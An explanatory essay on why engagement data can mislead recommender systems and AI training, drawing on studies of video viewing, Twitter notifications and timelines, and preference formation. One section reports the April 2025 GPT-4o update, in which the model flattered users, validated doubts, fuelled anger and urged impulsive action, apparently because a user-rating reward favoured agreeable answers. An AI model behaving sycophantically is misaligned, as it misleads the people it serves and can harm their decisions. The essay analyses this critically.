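Companies that run recommender systems, the software that picks which posts or videos people see, have enormous records of what users do but very few of their considered judgements. They usually treat engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, as a sign of value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even when a company wants only to make its users happy.

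In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each video, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability p. Only when it doesn't can the thoughtful self decide whether to stop. The thoughtful self remains interested after each video with probability q. A video is worth v on average while she is interested and nothing afterwards, and each one costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. If she opens the app,

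expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the videos she wants and the second covers those she watches after losing interest. The thoughtful self foresees this and doesn't open the app if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, so a wanted video gains her 0.5 and an unwanted one costs her 1.

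| What the platform offers | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Videos that interest her for longer (q = 0.83) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching (p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder still (p = 0.7) | 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Harder again (p = 0.75) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

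Making videos more interesting and making them harder to stop watching both raise her average viewing from 5 to 6 videos, but only the first makes her better off. The platform can't tell from her viewing time which change it has made. Even the full pattern of long and short sessions would not always show the difference. A user who wants five videos and watches one too many produces the same pattern as a user who wants two and watches four too many, provided the second user values those two enough to open the app.

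In the last row, three unwanted videos would outweigh the benefit of the five she wants, so she gives up the app. She watches the most just before that point, an average of 7.5 videos, where her benefit is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, maximising engagement always leads to this zero-benefit point.

In practice, moreish videos may also be more enjoyable, so raising p and v together can, up to a point, make her better off. Engagement can also mislead when there is no temptation, as when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed one short one. Engagement is a fairly safe guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value.

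A small survey could show which kind of content a platform has. If users say they want five videos and watch six, the gap of one equals p/(1 − p), so p is one half. The platform could also ask how satisfied people are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, Kleinberg and colleagues would conclude that the content is valuable but also very moreish. The platform could then use its much larger records of behaviour, because it would know where they are misleading.

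These methods rely on what people say to determine what they value. If the woman says five out of embarrassment when she wanted six, the platform will wrongly infer a temptation. The model also assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues do not fit it to any data.

Based on the model, a platform that is unsure can let users add reminders to take a break, as some platforms already do. The reminders should make little difference if the content isn't very moreish, but if it is, they can reduce viewing considerably and leave the user better off. Minimising the time people regret is a poor goal, though, because a platform could achieve it by driving everyone away.

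### Anchoring value in one button

Some kinds of behaviour are much better evidence of value than others. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) anchors its measure of value to the "See less often" button, which Twitter users can press when they dislike a notification that recommends tweets. The paper assumes that nobody who presses the button values the notification. It uses three days of Twitter data to estimate how likely a user was to value a notification, given everything else the user did with it.

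An invented example shows how the anchor works and how it can fail. Suppose users receive 1,000 notifications, value half of them and open 400. They press the button on 50, including 40 they had opened. If those 50 are typical of the 500 that users don't value, users opened 80 per cent of the 500, which is 400. Those would be all the notifications they opened, so opening one would prove that the user did not value it.

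This is wrong because people often open a notification to find out what it is and only then reject it. The same problem arose in the Twitter data. Before the researchers allowed for it, their model estimated a 32 per cent chance that a user valued a notification she had clicked on, well below the 50 per cent they had assumed for notifications in general.

To correct the model, they needed another estimate of how often people open notifications they don't value. They used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that users valued none of them. If users in the example opened 30 per cent of the random notifications, they would have opened about 150 of the 500 they didn't value. They would therefore have valued the other 250, or about 63 per cent, of the 400 notifications they opened.

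In the Twitter data, the correction raised the figure for a click from 32 to 65 per cent. The figure was 77 per cent for watching a video, 93 per cent for replying and 95 per cent for staying on the tweet for more than 12 seconds.

These figures look sensible, but that was also the main test the researchers applied to them. They recommend comparing the estimates with what users say in surveys, but did not do so in this study. The method also assumes that nobody values a random notification and that nobody rejects upsetting news she is glad to have seen, both of which are hard to believe. Its advantage is that these assumptions are explicit, so others can dispute them. A platform that chooses its own weights for clicks and replies and adds them up also makes assumptions about value, but they are harder to see.

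### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with users' own judgements. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

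The table shows how the tweets Twitter picked differed from the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation of each measure among the most recent tweets.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship, political tweets only | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side, political tweets only | +0.24 |
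| Reader's feelings about her political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. Users also rated its tweets very slightly higher overall, so behaviour and judgement agreed. They conflicted on political tweets, where users preferred the recent ones. This conflict is partly an inference, because the experiments measured time on the whole platform, not time spent on political tweets.

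Milli and colleagues then used people's answers as the anchor. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, they kept the ten that person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's selection. But almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

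People can therefore favour their own side in their considered answers, just as they can in their clicks. A reader may sincerely want to see her opponents insulted, and correcting for temptation or self-image would not remove that wish. Whether a platform should satisfy it also depends on other people's interests. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, readers saw much less hostility without seeing more from their own side. That version adds a judgement about what is good for society that did not come from readers' clicks or answers.

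These re-rankings were exploratory, and the small pool of tweets limits what they can show. Twitter's ranking had selected about half of the pool, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents for anyone to prefer. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. The study measured reactions to single tweets, and it is unclear whether those reactions last. Guess and co-authors, whom Milli and colleagues cite, found that Facebook's and Instagram's rankings had no significant effect on people's hostility to the other side over up to three months.

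### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. It had finished releasing the update three days earlier. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

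OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give to answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 2 on the main signal and 1 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 1 and 3. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the totals are 2 + w and 1 + 3w, so training favours flattery once w is above one half. Neither set of scores shows what w should be. In its account, OpenAI does not separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, and says only that each may have played a part.

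A thumbs-up is a judgement, though it is easy to mistake for behaviour because people give it while using the product. The user is reporting her opinion of an answer and gives up nothing to do so. The judgement is usually quick, and it comes only from people who bother to press the button. A thumbs-up may also mean something other than approval. Milli and colleagues decided against using likes as the anchor in their study of notifications because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

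The update was more complicated than a conflict between behaviour and judgement. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product. The results were good, and so were the results of its standard evaluations, but none of those evaluations tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

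Flattery can distort behaviour and quick judgements in the same direction, because people come back for praise and also like to believe it. So the agreement between usage and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings offered little reassurance.

OpenAI responded by changing which evidence it relied on. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it added that testers' concerns could in future block a release even when the user data looked good. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should help with praise that people soon tire of, but someone could be happy with a flattering adviser for years. OpenAI also has a written standard, the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy whether or not users like it. Such a standard is less vulnerable to flattery, but users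 may reasonably ask who wrote it.

### When there may be no fixed preference to find

The two equations assume that the videos had some value to the woman before anyone measured it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences as they answer. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the odds are the same. They may also express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose, rate or name a price. After choosing, they tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preferences were weak.

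If so, surveys and recommender systems may create some of the preferences they measure. This is a bigger worry for a train nobody has ridden than for a bus the commuter takes every day. Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should pay attention to how AI systems change people's preferences, and aim for changes that people endorse on reflection. But a system that can shape what people want may also be able to shape what they endorse, which is one reason Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation.

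*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that even stable preferences are not the same as values. People form preferences by applying values and reasons to a particular case, and the preference does not record which ones they used. Suppose two raters prefer the same condolence letter, one because it is honest and the other because it is kind. A reward model treats their answers as identical, so it can't predict from them that the raters would disagree about a letter that is kind but untrue.

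Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people can't always measure their values on one scale. Someone might be unable to say whether a career in medicine or in music would be better for her, and an extra £500 a year for either would not settle it. If many such people had to choose and split evenly, with or without the extra £500, a logit model would imply, possibly wrongly, that the careers were equally good on average and that money hardly mattered to them.

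This criticism applies to much current research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as the standards of a good assistant, and the people affected would negotiate those standards. A good assistant doesn't flatter people, even if they prefer the flattering answer in every comparison. But people disagree about standards as well as about answers, and the negotiators would still need evidence of what people care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

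Commuting is a task of this kind, and a shared preference model can summarise it usefully without describing everything the commuter values. A planner can use £12 an hour to forecast ridership without believing that she has that figure in mind. Bernheim and Rangel similarly regard utility functions as tools for organising and predicting choices, with no direct role in deciding what is good for people. The planner can also check how good the summary is. If several reasonable ways of asking give between £11 and £13, it hardly matters which one he uses. If they give between £4 and £20, he should report the range and check whether the rail line is still justified at both ends.

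This defence is weaker when a machine searches for whatever scores highest. The planner applies his estimate to a few routes similar to those commuters already use. A recommender system can search millions of videos, and the highest-scoring ones are likely to include those whose scores most exaggerate their value. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a slightly moreish feed does the viewer very little harm, but the feed that maximises her viewing leaves her no better off than if she had never opened the app.
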